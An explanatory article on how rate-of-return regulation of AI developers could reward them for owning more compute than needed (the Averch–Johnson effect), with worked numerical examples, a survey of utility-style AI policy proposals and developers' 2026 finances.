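# Overbuilding of computing capacity by AI developers under rate-of-return regulation

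## What a rate base is, and who wants AI regulated as a utility

Rate-of-return regulation, or cost-of-service regulation, is a way of setting prices for a company that faces little or no competition. A public authority adds up what the company spends to provide its service, allows it a percentage return on the money invested in its plant, and sets prices that should bring in the total. American states have long regulated electricity companies this way. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* describes the arrangement as a bargain in which the state grants a utility a monopoly over a territory, and the utility accepts a duty to serve and public control over its prices and investments.

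Several writers have proposed extending utility law to AI developers, the companies that train and sell the most capable AI models. These companies need very large amounts of compute, meaning AI chips and the data centers, networks and power equipment that run them. If regulators allowed developers a return on invested capital, as with traditional utilities, a developer might earn more by owning more compute than its service needs. Economists call this incentive to overinvest the Averch–Johnson effect. No AI developer operates under such rules today, so any forecast of how one would behave is an inference from economic theory, utility law, the record of electricity and telephone companies, and current facts about AI chips and developers' finances.

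### How a regulator arrives at a price

Prices come out of a proceeding called a rate case. Two things usually set one off, as Jamison explains in *Rate of Return Regulation*: the company complains that it earns less than its investors require, or the regulator or a consumer group suspects that it earns more. The regulator picks a test period, normally at least a year, measures or forecasts the company's costs over that period, and works out the revenue requirement, which is the yearly revenue the company may collect:

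revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + *s* × rate base

Operating costs are the costs of whatever the company uses up within a year, such as supplies and wages. For an AI developer, the largest would include electricity, engineers' pay and any computing it rents. Depreciation is the yearly charge for an asset's wear and obsolescence. It gradually returns the purchase price to investors over the asset's book life, which is the number of years over which the company spreads that price in its accounts. The rate base is the value of the assets the company devotes to the regulated service, minus the depreciation already charged on them. To value these assets, American regulators mostly start from what the company originally paid. In some jurisdictions they also leave out assets the company had no good reason to buy or that do not serve customers.

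The remaining term, *s*, is the allowed return, the yearly percentage the company may earn on its rate base. Jamison also uses *s* for the cost of capital, the yearly percentage investors require to finance the firm. The two should match in a well-run rate case. Here *s* is only the allowed return and *r* is the cost of capital, because the argument that the firm will overbuild depends on a gap between them.

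Applying the formula to AI requires three more terms. An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work in running an AI model. Training is the computation that builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data. Inference is the computation that produces answers for users once the model exists.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has just bought $100 billion of compute and has no other assets. It depreciates the compute in equal yearly amounts over five years (the "straight-line" method), or $20 billion a year. Its operating costs are $30 billion a year. The regulator sets *s* at 10% because half the money came from lenders at 8% and half from shareholders who require 12%. The return is therefore $10 billion, of which lenders receive $4 billion in interest and shareholders $6 billion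 in profit. With a 25% tax on profits, the rate in Jamison's illustration, the developer must earn $8 billion before tax to leave shareholders their $6 billion, so the calculation includes $2 billion of tax. The revenue requirement is $62 billion, and the regulator sets subscription and metered-use prices so that expected sales will raise that sum.

The first column of figures below gives this base case. The other two show what happens if the developer spends another $1 billion before the rate case, either on operating costs or on compute.

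| $ billion, first year | Base case | $1 billion more operating costs | $1 billion more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate base | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| Operating costs | 30 | 31 | 30 |
| Depreciation | 20 | 20 | 20.2 |
| Taxes | 2 | 2 | 2.02 |
| Return to investors | 10 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Revenue requirement | 62 | 63 | 62.32 |

The developer passes operating costs through to customers without profit, but earns a return on capital for as long as the capital stays in the rate base. If it spends an extra $1 billion on electricity or salaries, its revenue rises by $1 billion, but all of that goes to the power company or the staff and none to investors. An extra $1 billion of compute raises first-year revenue by only $320 million, but $100 million of that goes to the people who financed the purchase.

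Whether that $100 million is a gain depends on *r*. If investors require a 10% return, the $100 million only compensates them for the use of their money, and the developer has no reason to want the extra compute. If they require 8%, $20 million of it is surplus, which the company could earn only by buying the compute. Jamison warns that a company whose allowed return is higher than it needs can enrich its shareholders through unnecessary investment, provided the regulator does not catch it.

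The two kinds of spending are cleanly separated only at the time of the rate case. Prices then stay fixed until the next one, so in the meantime a developer that cuts its electricity bill keeps the saving, and one that overspends bears the loss. The rate base also shrinks quickly. After a year, the imaginary developer's compute is valued at $80 billion in the accounts, and the return falls to $8 billion unless the company has bought more. Depreciation takes 20% of the developer's rate base in a year, compared with 5% in Jamison's example of an electricity company.

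### What people mean when they call AI a utility

The phrase covers several quite different ideas, and most of them would leave a developer's profits alone.

The best-known comparison of AI to a utility is a sales pitch that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made at BlackRock's infrastructure summit in Washington on March 11, 2026. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* quotes him describing a future in which "intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water" and people buy it "on a meter". He meant a way of charging for tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies measure use, and did not ask for a regulator. Gizmodo took the remark as a hint of public subsidy, since OpenAI's finance chief had earlier spoken of a federal "backstop" for data center financing, an idea the company's executives later backed away from. According to *Sam Altman admits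 AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Altman also said in the talk that OpenAI was pursuing gigawatt-scale data center campuses, with the aim of making AI "too cheap to meter". If a company that owned campuses of that size were regulated as a utility, it would bring a very large rate base to its first rate case.

Treating AI as a utility can also mean public ownership. The Reuters columnist Mike Dolan discusses this in *Will AI become a public utility?* (2026), his June column reprinted in The Sun Daily. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take 50% stakes in the big AI companies and hold them in a sovereign wealth fund. President Trump said he would look into a similar partnership with the public, and his officials had held early talks with AI companies about voluntarily ceding shares. A state shareholding does not cap what a company charges or earns,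 so it would not by itself create the incentive to overbuild in the worked example. It might complicate matters if a cap came later, because the government would collect part of the return on any unnecessary compute its own regulator allowed.

Jacobin's July 2025 essay *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* is closer to the traditional sense. It calls for regulating AI as a public utility, alongside a public jobs program for displaced workers, arguing that the models resemble electric infrastructure. But its opening argument is about dangerous capabilities and lost livelihoods, not overcharging.

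The fullest legal account is *AI as a Public Utility* (October 2026) by Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor who directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University. Sitaraman explains that lawmakers judged what counts as a utility by family resemblance, without a mechanical test, and over time included railroads, banks, grain elevators and even blacksmiths who shod horses. Such businesses tend to supply a service that other activities depend on, in a market where competition works poorly. Whether competition works poorly in AI is disputed. Besides preventing high prices, lawmakers wanted reliable service, equal treatment of customers, wide access and infrastructure built at scale.

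Sitaraman adds that utility regulation has always been a collection of tools. A legislature can apply some of them to an industry without the others, so someone can want AI regulated as a utility without wanting a rate base.

### Which proposals would set prices or returns

Sitaraman had already covered the tools with Tejas Narechania in an October 2023 policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the industry into four layers (hardware, cloud computing, models and applications) and concentrate on three remedies. Structural separation would keep a company in one layer from owning a business in another. Nondiscrimination rules would require it to treat all its customers alike, including its own subsidiaries. Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to switch or combine suppliers. Sitaraman and Narechania also discuss licensing and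 a public option, a government-run cloud service that competes with the private ones.

In the brief, Sitaraman and Narechania write that regulators in some industries have added price setting to nondiscrimination rules, to stop firms from restricting output and raising prices while leaving them a reasonable return on invested capital. For AI, they come closest to price setting when they call for cloud providers to offer uniform, publicly available prices, which would require each provider to charge all customers the same price but still let it choose that price. In the full-length version, *An Antimonopoly Approach*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) present utility law, industrial policy, public options and cooperative governance as ways to promote competition.

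The clearest mention of return regulation is in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *After the AI Crash* (2026), a set of reforms for Congress to take up if the AI investment boom collapses. It lists "rate of return or price regulation" among the traditional tools for regulating markets like chips, cloud computing and foundation models (the large general-purpose models that applications run on), and recommends that Congress consider which tools suit which market. It also offers starting lists for foundation models and cloud computing, neither of which includes an allowed return. The list for foundation models has nondiscrimination and interoperability, and the one for cloud computing adds requirements to verify customers' identity, limits on foreign ownership and designation as critical infrastructure.

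Another reform in the same paper would largely remove developers' incentive to overbuild. It would forbid companies that develop AI models from owning data centers, chip manufacturing or power generation, and is modeled on the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking. Developers could still buy computing from cloud companies, but those payments would be operating costs, which a regulated company recovers without profit. Developers would have almost no computing capacity in their rate base on which to earn a return. Cloud companies could have the same incentive to overbuild if a regulator allowed them a return on their capital. Both measures are called utility regulation, but rate-of-return regulation would encourage developers to own more capital, while the ownership ban would make them own less.

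The group's other work takes a similar approach. In a report on "AI neutrality," summarized in Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI*, Asad Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan propose banning unreasonable discrimination among similar customers in access, speed, cost and quality. Their proposal addresses cost only by limiting differences between those customers. The summaries in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's catalog of its papers since 2023, mention separation, neutrality, public cloud services and fairer procurement, but not an allowed return.

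Proposals in Congress have gone furthest on licensing and safety oversight. In early December 2026 there were three measures on advanced AI, which were Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes their common structure as a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and a power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would also create a licensing regime that requires approval before a model's release. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covered transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of these provisions would set a developer's prices, allowed return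 or rate base.

### Two ways of building too much

A legislature could therefore put an AI developer under rate-of-return regulation, though no current measure does. Whether the developer would then own too much compute depends on what "too much" means.

In one sense, a developer overbuilds when it owns more compute than the cheapest way of supplying its service requires. Suppose the imaginary developer could give its users exactly the same service with $80 billion of compute instead of $100 billion if it also spent $3 billion a year on engineers to make its models run more efficiently. The other $20 billion of compute costs $4 billion a year in depreciation alone, so a developer that keeps it is overbuilding.

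The other meaning compares the regulated developer with an unregulated one, and a developer can overbuild in one sense but not the other. An unregulated monopolist may hold back supply to keep prices high. If a regulator forces its prices down, more people will use the service, and the company will need more compute to serve them without wasting any. Unregulated competitors, however, may build too much. Sitaraman and Narechania recall that American railroads, competing freely, laid track at great cost, then fought over prices until they went bankrupt or merged, and abandoned some of their lines. They suggest that limits on entry might prevent similar waste among AI model companies. If today's developers are in a race of that kind, a regulated one could build less than they do and still own more compute than its customers need.

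## How an allowed return rewards extra compute

Economists first worked out the incentive to overbuild with telephone companies in mind. In *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, Averch and Johnson (1962) modeled a monopoly that maximizes profit while a regulator limits its rate of return, and applied the model to the American telephone and telegraph industry. They concluded that the firm would not produce its output at the lowest cost. Corey (1971), in *The Averch and Johnson Proposition*, quotes their central claim that the firm will "substitute capital for the other factor of production" if the allowed return is higher than the cost of capital but lower than the return the firm would earn without a limit.

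### The developer's choice

In a version of the model for AI, the two inputs are *K*, the dollar value of the compute a developer owns, and *L*, the number of researchers and engineers it employs. Each employee costs *w* a year. *R*(*K*, *L*) is the yearly revenue the developer gets from using both inputs well, after paying for electricity. As before, *r* is the cost of capital and *s* is the allowed return. The developer writes off a share δ of the compute's value each year as depreciation. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of natural monopoly*, presents the original model without depreciation. Depreciation on AI chips is too large to leave out, and adding it changes the algebra very little. The model ignores taxes.

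The developer's yearly profit is

profit = *R*(*K*, *L*) − *wL* − (*r* + δ)*K*

Here "profit" means what remains after investors receive their required return, so they are satisfied even when profit is zero. Owning a dollar's worth of compute for a year costs *r* + δ, where *r* is the investors' required return and δ is the value the compute loses.

Without regulation, the developer buys compute until one more dollar of it would bring in only *r* + δ a year, and hires engineers until one more would bring in only *w*. This also minimizes the cost of producing whatever output it has chosen.

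A regulator now limits what the developer may earn after paying its staff and charging depreciation:

*R*(*K*, *L*) − *wL* − δ*K* ≤ *sK*

This is the revenue requirement from a rate case, rearranged and without the taxes. To find the best choice under such a limit, economists subtract a penalty from the firm's profit. The penalty is the amount by which the firm exceeds the limit, multiplied by a number λ:

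*R* − *wL* − (*r* + δ)*K* − λ[*R* − *wL* − (*s* + δ)*K*]

The multiplier λ is how much the developer's profit would rise if the regulator let it earn one dollar more than the limit.

At the best choice, no small change in staff or compute can improve this expression. Let *n* be the extra yearly revenue from one more engineer and *m* the extra yearly revenue from one more dollar of compute. For staff, the condition is

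(1 − λ)(*n* − *w*) = 0, so *n* = *w*

and the hiring rule is the same as before. For compute, it is

*m* − (*r* + δ) − λ[*m* − (*s* + δ)] = 0

which, solved for *m*, becomes

*m* = (*r* + δ) − [λ/(1 − λ)] × (*s* − *r*)

When the limit binds, λ lies between 0 and 1. Since *s* is greater than *r*, the developer subtracts something from the true cost of compute before deciding how much to buy. It therefore stops at a point where the last dollar of compute brings in less than *r* + δ, as if compute were cheaper than it is. Engineers still have to earn their full pay. Joskow describes this as a wedge between the firm's actual cost of capital and its effective cost. (His chapter prints 1 + λ in the rewritten condition, but the condition he starts from gives 1 − λ.)

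The same result has a simpler reading. When the limit binds, revenue minus staff costs equals exactly (*s* + δ)*K*. Put that into the profit formula, and everything cancels except

profit = (*s* − *r*)*K*

The regulator sets *s* and investors set *r*, so the developer controls only *K*. It makes the most profit by choosing the largest amount of compute on which it can still earn *s*.

### A worked example

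Suppose that a developer's revenue after paying its staff is *A* × *K*^0.6, where *A* represents the size of the market. Doubling the compute raises this net revenue by only about 52%, because customers buy more of the service only at a lower price and because extra compute is less useful without proportionally more staff. The developer follows the same hiring rule with or without regulation, so the same revenue curve applies in both cases. Let *r* be 8%, *s* 10% and δ 20%, so a dollar of compute costs 28 cents a year to own. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier rate case, and a different asset life would change them.

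An unregulated monopolist buys compute until the last dollar brings in 28 cents:

0.6 × *A* × *K*^−0.4 = 0.28

The average dollar of compute then brings in 0.28/0.6, or about 46.7 cents. After 20 cents of depreciation, the monopolist earns 26.7% on its compute, so a 10% limit binds.

The regulated developer buys compute until the average dollar brings in 30 cents, which is 20 cents of depreciation and the 10% it may earn:

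*A* × *K*^−0.4 = 0.30

Dividing one condition by the other shows that the regulated developer owns (0.467/0.30)^2.5 times as much compute as the monopolist, or about 3.0 times. The regulated developer's last dollar of compute brings in 0.6 × 30 cents, or 18 cents a year, while its true cost is 28 cents a year.

If the monopolist owns $100 billion of compute, the regulated developer owns about $302 billion. Its net revenue is $90.5 billion a year. Subtracting $60.4 billion for depreciation and $24.1 billion for investors' required return leaves a profit of $6.0 billion, or 2% of $302 billion. The monopolist's profit was $18.7 billion, so regulation cuts the developer's profit by about two-thirds even though it triples the developer's compute.

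The developer is willing to spend 28 cents a year to bring in 18 because its earlier purchases bring in much more than they cost, and the regulator will not let it keep all of the difference. If it stopped at $200 billion, it would have to give up revenue until its return fell to 10%, and would be left with 2% of $200 billion, or $4 billion. Buying more compute uses up the surplus while adding to the rate base, so each extra dollar spent gains the developer 2 cents a year until the total reaches $302 billion. Beyond that, the compute can no longer earn 10% on average, and each further dollar loses 10 cents a year.

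In the earlier formula, λ is 5/6. The formula multiplies the gap of two percentage points between *s* and *r* by five, so the developer treats compute as costing 18% a year instead of 28%. A small error in the allowed return can therefore distort investment a lot.

### How much of the extra compute is overbuilding

Although compute triples, most of the increase serves extra sales that the monopolist's higher price had ruled out, rather than going to waste. Netz (1998), in a survey of price regulation, cites the economist David Baron's observation that a regulated firm of this kind would like its price to be as low as possible, since higher sales give it a reason to employ more capital.

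Separating useful compute from overbuilding requires an assumption about how compute (*K*) and staff (*L*) combine. Suppose that output is the square root of *K* × *L*, so that doubling both inputs doubles output, and that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 4%. These assumptions reproduce the *K*^0.6 curve exactly. The regulated developer then produces 2.42 times the monopolist's output and charges about 20% less for it. The cheapest way to produce that much is with 2.42 times the monopolist's compute and staff, which means $242 billion of compute. The developer owns $302 billion. Of the $202 billion it has added, $142 billion is needed to produce the larger output at the lowest cost, and $60 billion is overbuilding.

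The $60 billion of excess compute costs $16.7 billion a year to own, but the developer also employs about 20% fewer people than the cheapest mix would require, which saves it $13.4 billion a year. The service therefore costs $3.3 billion a year more than it needs to, or about 2.5%. On these figures, customers are better off than they would be with an unregulated monopolist, but worse off than if the developer produced the same output efficiently.

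The split depends on the assumptions behind the curve. If output depended more on compute and less on staff (with exponents of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.5 each, and demand adjusted to keep the same net-revenue curve), the developer would still own $302 billion of compute, but only $26 billion of it would be excess. Netz states the general rule that the inefficiency grows with the firm's ability to substitute one input for another. If every unit of service needed fixed amounts of compute and staff time, the developer would expand its output without overbuilding.

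### What excess compute would replace

AI developers have substitutes for compute. Engineers can rewrite the software that runs a model so that each answer takes fewer calculations, or design a smaller model that does the same job. Better training data can make up for a shorter training run. A developer can also test an idea on a small model before running a large experiment, which takes judgment and time. Most of the cost of these alternatives is salaries and purchased services, which earn no return if the regulator treats them as operating costs.

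The developer described earlier could deliver the same service with $80 billion of compute instead of $100 billion by spending another $3 billion a year on engineers. With *r* at 8% and depreciation at 20%, the $20 billion of compute costs $5.6 billion a year to own, so the change would save $2.6 billion a year. But at an allowed return of 10%, customers would pay $3 billion a year less, and the developer would lose $400 million a year of profit. It therefore has a reason not to hire the engineers, even though the saving is more than six times the profit it would lose.

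A regulated developer would still have reasons to be efficient. The hiring rule is unchanged, and in the worked example the developer employs almost twice as many people as the monopolist. Suppose its engineers find a way to serve each customer with less compute, and it can sell the freed capacity to new customers at a price that increases its total revenue. It can then support a larger rate base and earn more profit. It has less reason to pursue savings that would leave it owning less. It would probably welcome research that lets a data center serve more people, but be slower to pursue research that would let it do without the data center.

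Joskow points out that the overbuilding firm in the model puts everything it buys to productive use and is inefficient only in the proportions of its inputs. An engineer inspecting the $302 billion of compute might therefore find every chip busy, and the excess would show up only in a comparison with another way of running the service.

This is because useless compute brings in no revenue. To cover depreciation of 20% and earn the allowed return of 10%, the developer needs 30 cents of net revenue a year for every dollar in its rate base. If it switched off $1 billion of working compute, it would lose about $180 million a year and could no longer earn 10% on everything it owned. Raising prices wouldn't make up the difference, because in the example it would drive away so many customers that revenue would fall.

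Some customers would stay, though. If enough do that a higher price brings in more total revenue, a developer can put idle chips in its rate base and have its customers pay for them. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of university lecture notes, describes a regulated firm that has expanded so far that selling more would reduce its revenue. Such a firm gains by buying unproductive capital, a practice often called gold-plating. An AI developer might be able to do the same if businesses had built their work around its models and could not easily leave. Overpaying for working chips would have a similar effect, because it adds dollars to the rate base without adding output. *Regulation and Conspiracy* (1965), an article on electric utilities, noted that the prices a utility pays for its inputs often help determine the profit it may earn.

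### Three mistakes about the model

In the model, moving the allowed return closer to the cost of capital makes overbuilding worse, although the formula (*s* − *r*)*K* seems to imply the opposite. The table repeats the worked example with different allowed returns, using the square-root assumption to find the cheapest mix.

| Allowed return | Compute owned ($ billion) | Compute in the cheapest mix for the same output ($ billion) | Overbuilding ($ billion) | Yearly profit ($ billion) |
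|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (earns 26.7%) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 18.7 |
| 20% | 147 | 136 | 11 | 17.6 |
| 12% | 257 | 213 | 44 | 10.3 |
| 10% | 302 | 242 | 60 | 6.0 |
| 8.5% | 343 | 268 | 75 | 1.7 |

A stricter limit leaves the developer with more surplus, so the developer must spread its revenue over more compute to bring its return down to the limit. Baumol and Klevorick (1970) call this result paradoxical and explain it in their review of the early literature, *Input Choices and Rate-of Return Regulation*. The result also has some empirical support. Netz reports that a 1976 study of American electric utilities by Hayashi and Trapani found that tighter regulation increased the distortion.

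The last column gives a reason for caution, because at 8.5% the developer overbuilds by $75 billion to gain $1.7 billion a year. A modest risk that the regulator would refuse to pay for some of the compute could deter it. If *s* equals *r* exactly, profit is zero whatever the developer owns, and the model no longer predicts any particular choice. In principle, some allowed return best balances lower prices against a worse mix of inputs. But as Joskow observes, a regulator would have to know the firm's technology, costs and demand to calculate it. With that knowledge, the regulator could work out the efficient mix directly and penalize the firm for departing from it.

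A regulated firm also does not necessarily produce more than an unregulated one. Economists widely believed that Averch and Johnson had proved that it must, until Baumol and Klevorick showed that this was false. Output does rise in the worked example, where the developer adds staff as well as compute. But the lecture notes explain that a firm that uses more capital may employ less labor, and that its output falls if the loss of labor outweighs the gain in capital. For an AI developer, that could happen if extra compute did the work of engineers so well that the developer let many of them go.

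In the model, a regulated developer has more compute per engineer than the cheapest way of producing its own output requires. People also mistakenly take this to mean that it has more compute per engineer than an unregulated developer. The two usually produce different amounts, and the cheapest mix of compute and engineers can change with scale. If a larger service needed proportionally more engineers to keep it running, the regulated developer could have less compute per engineer than its unregulated counterpart and still have more than the cheapest mix for its own output. A regulator therefore could not detect overbuilding simply by looking at what unregulated developers own.

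The model's regulator knows only the firm's cost of capital and lets the firm pass every cost into prices immediately, whereas real commissions audit the books, reject some spending, and leave prices fixed between rate cases. Joskow considers the model's assumptions extreme and the attempts to test it not particularly successful. He adds that studies of regulation and privatization have mostly found a different kind of waste, in which managers do not try hard enough to keep costs down. Netz reviews tests that mostly concern electricity companies and finds somewhat more evidence for the effect than against it. The derivation shows the direction of the incentive, but the threefold increase in the example is not a forecast.

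### Selling other products at a loss

A second result in the 1962 paper may matter as much for AI. Averch and Johnson argued that a regulated firm has an incentive to expand into other regulated markets even if it loses money there in the long run. This expansion may drive out or deter competitors that could do the work more cheaply. Netz explains the result for other markets generally, and notes that it holds only if the regulator counts at least some of the capital used in the new market in the firm's rate base. She writes that regulators commonly did so because a firm's products often share costs that are hard to divide.

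In the worked example, the regulated developer's last dollar of compute brings in 18 cents a year. The developer therefore gains by moving that dollar into any market where it would bring in more than 18 cents, although an unregulated company would need 28 cents to break even. This means the developer is willing to lose up to 10 cents a year on the first dollar it moves.

Suppose the developer can enter a second market, such as automated translation, where competitors set the price and need less compute than the developer does for the same work. A dollar of the developer's compute would bring in 24 cents a year there after staff costs. An unregulated developer would stay out. If the regulator applies the 10% limit to the company as a whole, a regulated developer makes the most profit by cutting the compute in its main market from $302 billion to $147 billion and putting $245 billion into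 translation. It loses $9.8 billion a year on translation, but its rate base rises to $392 billion and its total profit rises from $6.0 billion to $7.8 billion.

With less than half the compute serving them, customers in the main market get 44% less output at a price about 15% higher. The low earnings from translation reduce the company's average return, so it can charge these customers close to the monopoly price and still meet the regulator's limit.

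Grawe (1983), in *Intra-Firm Subsidization and Regulation*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, set out to prove that a regulated firm may sell below cost in an unregulated market, which he regarded as a conjecture that Averch and Johnson had not proved. He found that a firm may do this even when the regulator's limit is not tied to capital. In one of his numerical examples, the regulator limits a firm's revenue to 2.5 times its total costs, which cuts its profit from 32 to 30. The firm gets its profit back above 31 by entering a competitive market, where it sells at a price of 1.34 even though the last unit it makes costs about 3.2. Braeutigam and Panzar (1989), in *Diversification Incentives under "Price-Based" and "Cost-Based" Regulation*, later examined the question more rigorously and, by Netz's account, reached the same conclusion.

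Grawe also distinguishes this from predatory pricing, in which a company temporarily accepts losses to ruin its competitors and then raises prices. The regulated firm can sell below cost indefinitely, because its costs in the competitive market justify higher revenue in the monopoly market. Its competitors may go out of business even though it isn't trying to ruin them.

An AI developer could sell a secondary product, such as a coding assistant, an image generator or a search tool, for less than it costs to run. It could then include the chips that run the product in the rate base that customers of its main service pay for. Competitors with better software and fewer chips could lose customers to the developer.

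The incentive is weaker for products that are entirely free. In the example, a product has to bring in at least 18 cents a year for each dollar of compute behind it. A free chatbot that earns no advertising revenue and leads nobody to buy a subscription is no better for the developer than idle chips. Like idle chips, it would be profitable only if the developer could raise its other prices without losing revenue. A free service that leads enough people to subscribe could easily meet the 18-cent threshold. Companies also give products away for ordinary commercial reasons, such as building a user base, so a free chatbot would not by itself be evidence that regulation had distorted anything.

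A regulator could remove the incentive by keeping the other products' assets out of the rate base, provided it could tell which assets those were. Grawe imagines AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, growing wheat in Nebraska. Regulators would surely object to including the cost of the wheat in telephone rates. He then supposes that AT&T discovers a technology that produces wheat and telephone service together, which would make the costs of the two much harder to separate. AI data centers raise the same problem, because a single chip can answer a paying customer's request and then a free user's.

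## When the incentive would operate, and when it would reverse

The model of overbuilding describes a monopoly that could earn more than its regulator permits and whose allowed return is higher than its cost of capital. No AI developer clearly fitted that description in late 2026. If the allowed return were lower than the cost of capital, a developer would instead want to own too little compute.

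### What regulators allow and what investors require

In cases decided in the first half of 2026, American regulators allowed an average return on shareholders' equity of 9.84% for electric utilities and 9.83% for gas utilities, according to S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026). The Chinese news service 智通财经 reported in *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) that Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, used a nearly identical cost of capital, 9.74%, when he valued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

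Damodaran's percentage covers all of Anthropic's financing, while a utility's return on equity applies only to the part of the rate base that shareholders fund. Utilities borrow about half of their money, as Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) explain in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*. If they pay 5% interest on that half (an assumed figure), a utility with the average return on equity earns about 7.4% on its whole rate base. A developer that had to pay investors 9.74% would be 2.3 percentage points short, or $2.3 billion a year on $100 billion of compute.

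In the model, the developer's profit is (*s* − *r*)*K*, so every dollar of compute loses money when *s* is below *r*. Investors would not finance new data centers on those terms. If the law still obliged the developer to serve all its customers, as it obliges utilities, the developer would try to serve them with less compute of its own, even if that was wasteful. Suppose another $10 billion of compute would save $4 billion a year in engineers' pay. With *r* at 10% and depreciation at 20%, the compute costs $3 billion a year to own, so buying it would save $1 billion a year overall. But if *s* is 7.5%, the purchase would reduce customers' payments by $1.25 billion a year and the developer's profit by $250 million, so the developer would keep the engineers instead.

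American law does not require regulators to give every company the electric average. Rode and Fischbeck (2019), in *Regulated equity returns*, trace the legal standard to two Supreme Court decisions, *Bluefield* (1923) and *Hope* (1944). Under *Hope*, shareholders' return should match returns on other investments "having corresponding risks", and under *Bluefield* it should also be enough for the company to raise the money it needs. An AI developer could use both decisions to argue for more than 9.84%. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), Damodaran notes that five customers supply a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, that spending on AI may fall in bad times, and that the company's bond rating is BB+, one step below investment grade. Regulation might remove some of these risks, though, so his 9.74% might not be the right figure for a regulated Anthropic.

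The regulator would then have to decide how much more the developer needs. Many regulators start from the capital asset pricing model, which estimates the return that shareholders require as

required return on equity = risk-free rate + β × market risk premium

The risk-free rate is what a safe government bond pays. The market risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares in general, and β measures how strongly one company's shares move with the market. These inputs are highly debatable. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis applied the formula to utilities over the past three decades and found that regulators had allowed returns 0.5 to 2 percentage points above what shareholders required if the inputs were high, and 3 to 5 points above if they were low.

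Those are old companies in a stable business. Anthropic filed for its first public share sale only in October 2026, so any estimate of its β from share prices would be based on very little trading. 智通财经 reported that Damodaran's scenarios for its 2036 revenue range from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, says one can perhaps forecast a mature electric utility's cash flows, but doubts that anyone knows what the AI industry will look like in five years.

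When regulators have had to use their judgment, they have tended to be generous. Rode and Fischbeck examined 1,596 electric rate cases from 1980 to 2018 and found that the allowed return on equity averaged 5.1 percentage points above the risk-free rate. The difference grew over the period by more than the capital asset pricing model could explain. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that regulators tend to round allowed returns to whole numbers, although a fraction of a point can cost customers millions of dollars.

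A regulator of AI developers would also have to allow for failure. Suppose investors require an expected return of 10% and think a developer is equally likely to earn 20% or nothing. Their expected return is 10%, so they will invest. If a regulator caps the return at 12%, their expected return falls to 6% and they will not invest. To attract them, the cap would have to be at least 20%, unless the regulator also protected them against the developer's failure.

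Once the developer has succeeded, most of the risk may be over, and investors might finance further compute for a 10% return. An allowed return of 20% would then earn the developer a surplus of 10 cents a year on every extra dollar of compute that customers would pay for. The allowed return could therefore encourage overbuilding at this stage even if it had been too low to attract capital at the start. A consumer group would find it hard to show whether the surplus was a fair reward for the earlier risk or an overpayment.

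### Whether developers earn enough for a limit to matter

A limit on returns does not affect a company that earns less than the limit. The two best-known independent developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, both reported operating losses in their latest accounts.

| | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating result ($ billion) | Adjusted operating result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
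| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | about 2.6 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | −20.9 | not given |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | 10.0 | not given | −10.9 |

Anthropic's first-half figures come from the prospectus it filed on October 26, which *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) covers through news reports. The company added third-quarter figures a week later. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on expensive compute bought under short-term commitments, and also cited $2 billion of charges for a program that matches employees' donations. The adjusted result excludes those charges and stock-based pay. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) attributes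 $94 billion of it to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements. That adjustment does not affect whether a price cap would bind.

OpenAI is much further from a profit. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The 2025 loss comes from audited accounts that a journalist made public and that capefearadvisors summarize in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

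OpenAI's third-quarter costs were more than twice its revenue. A regulator could include those costs in a revenue requirement and authorize higher prices, but OpenAI would gain only if customers paid them. Customers might do so despite the current losses, since a fast-growing company may keep its prices low to win users. But as long as the company earns less than the allowed rate of return, an extra data center has to bring in enough sales revenue to cover its own cost, as it would without regulation.

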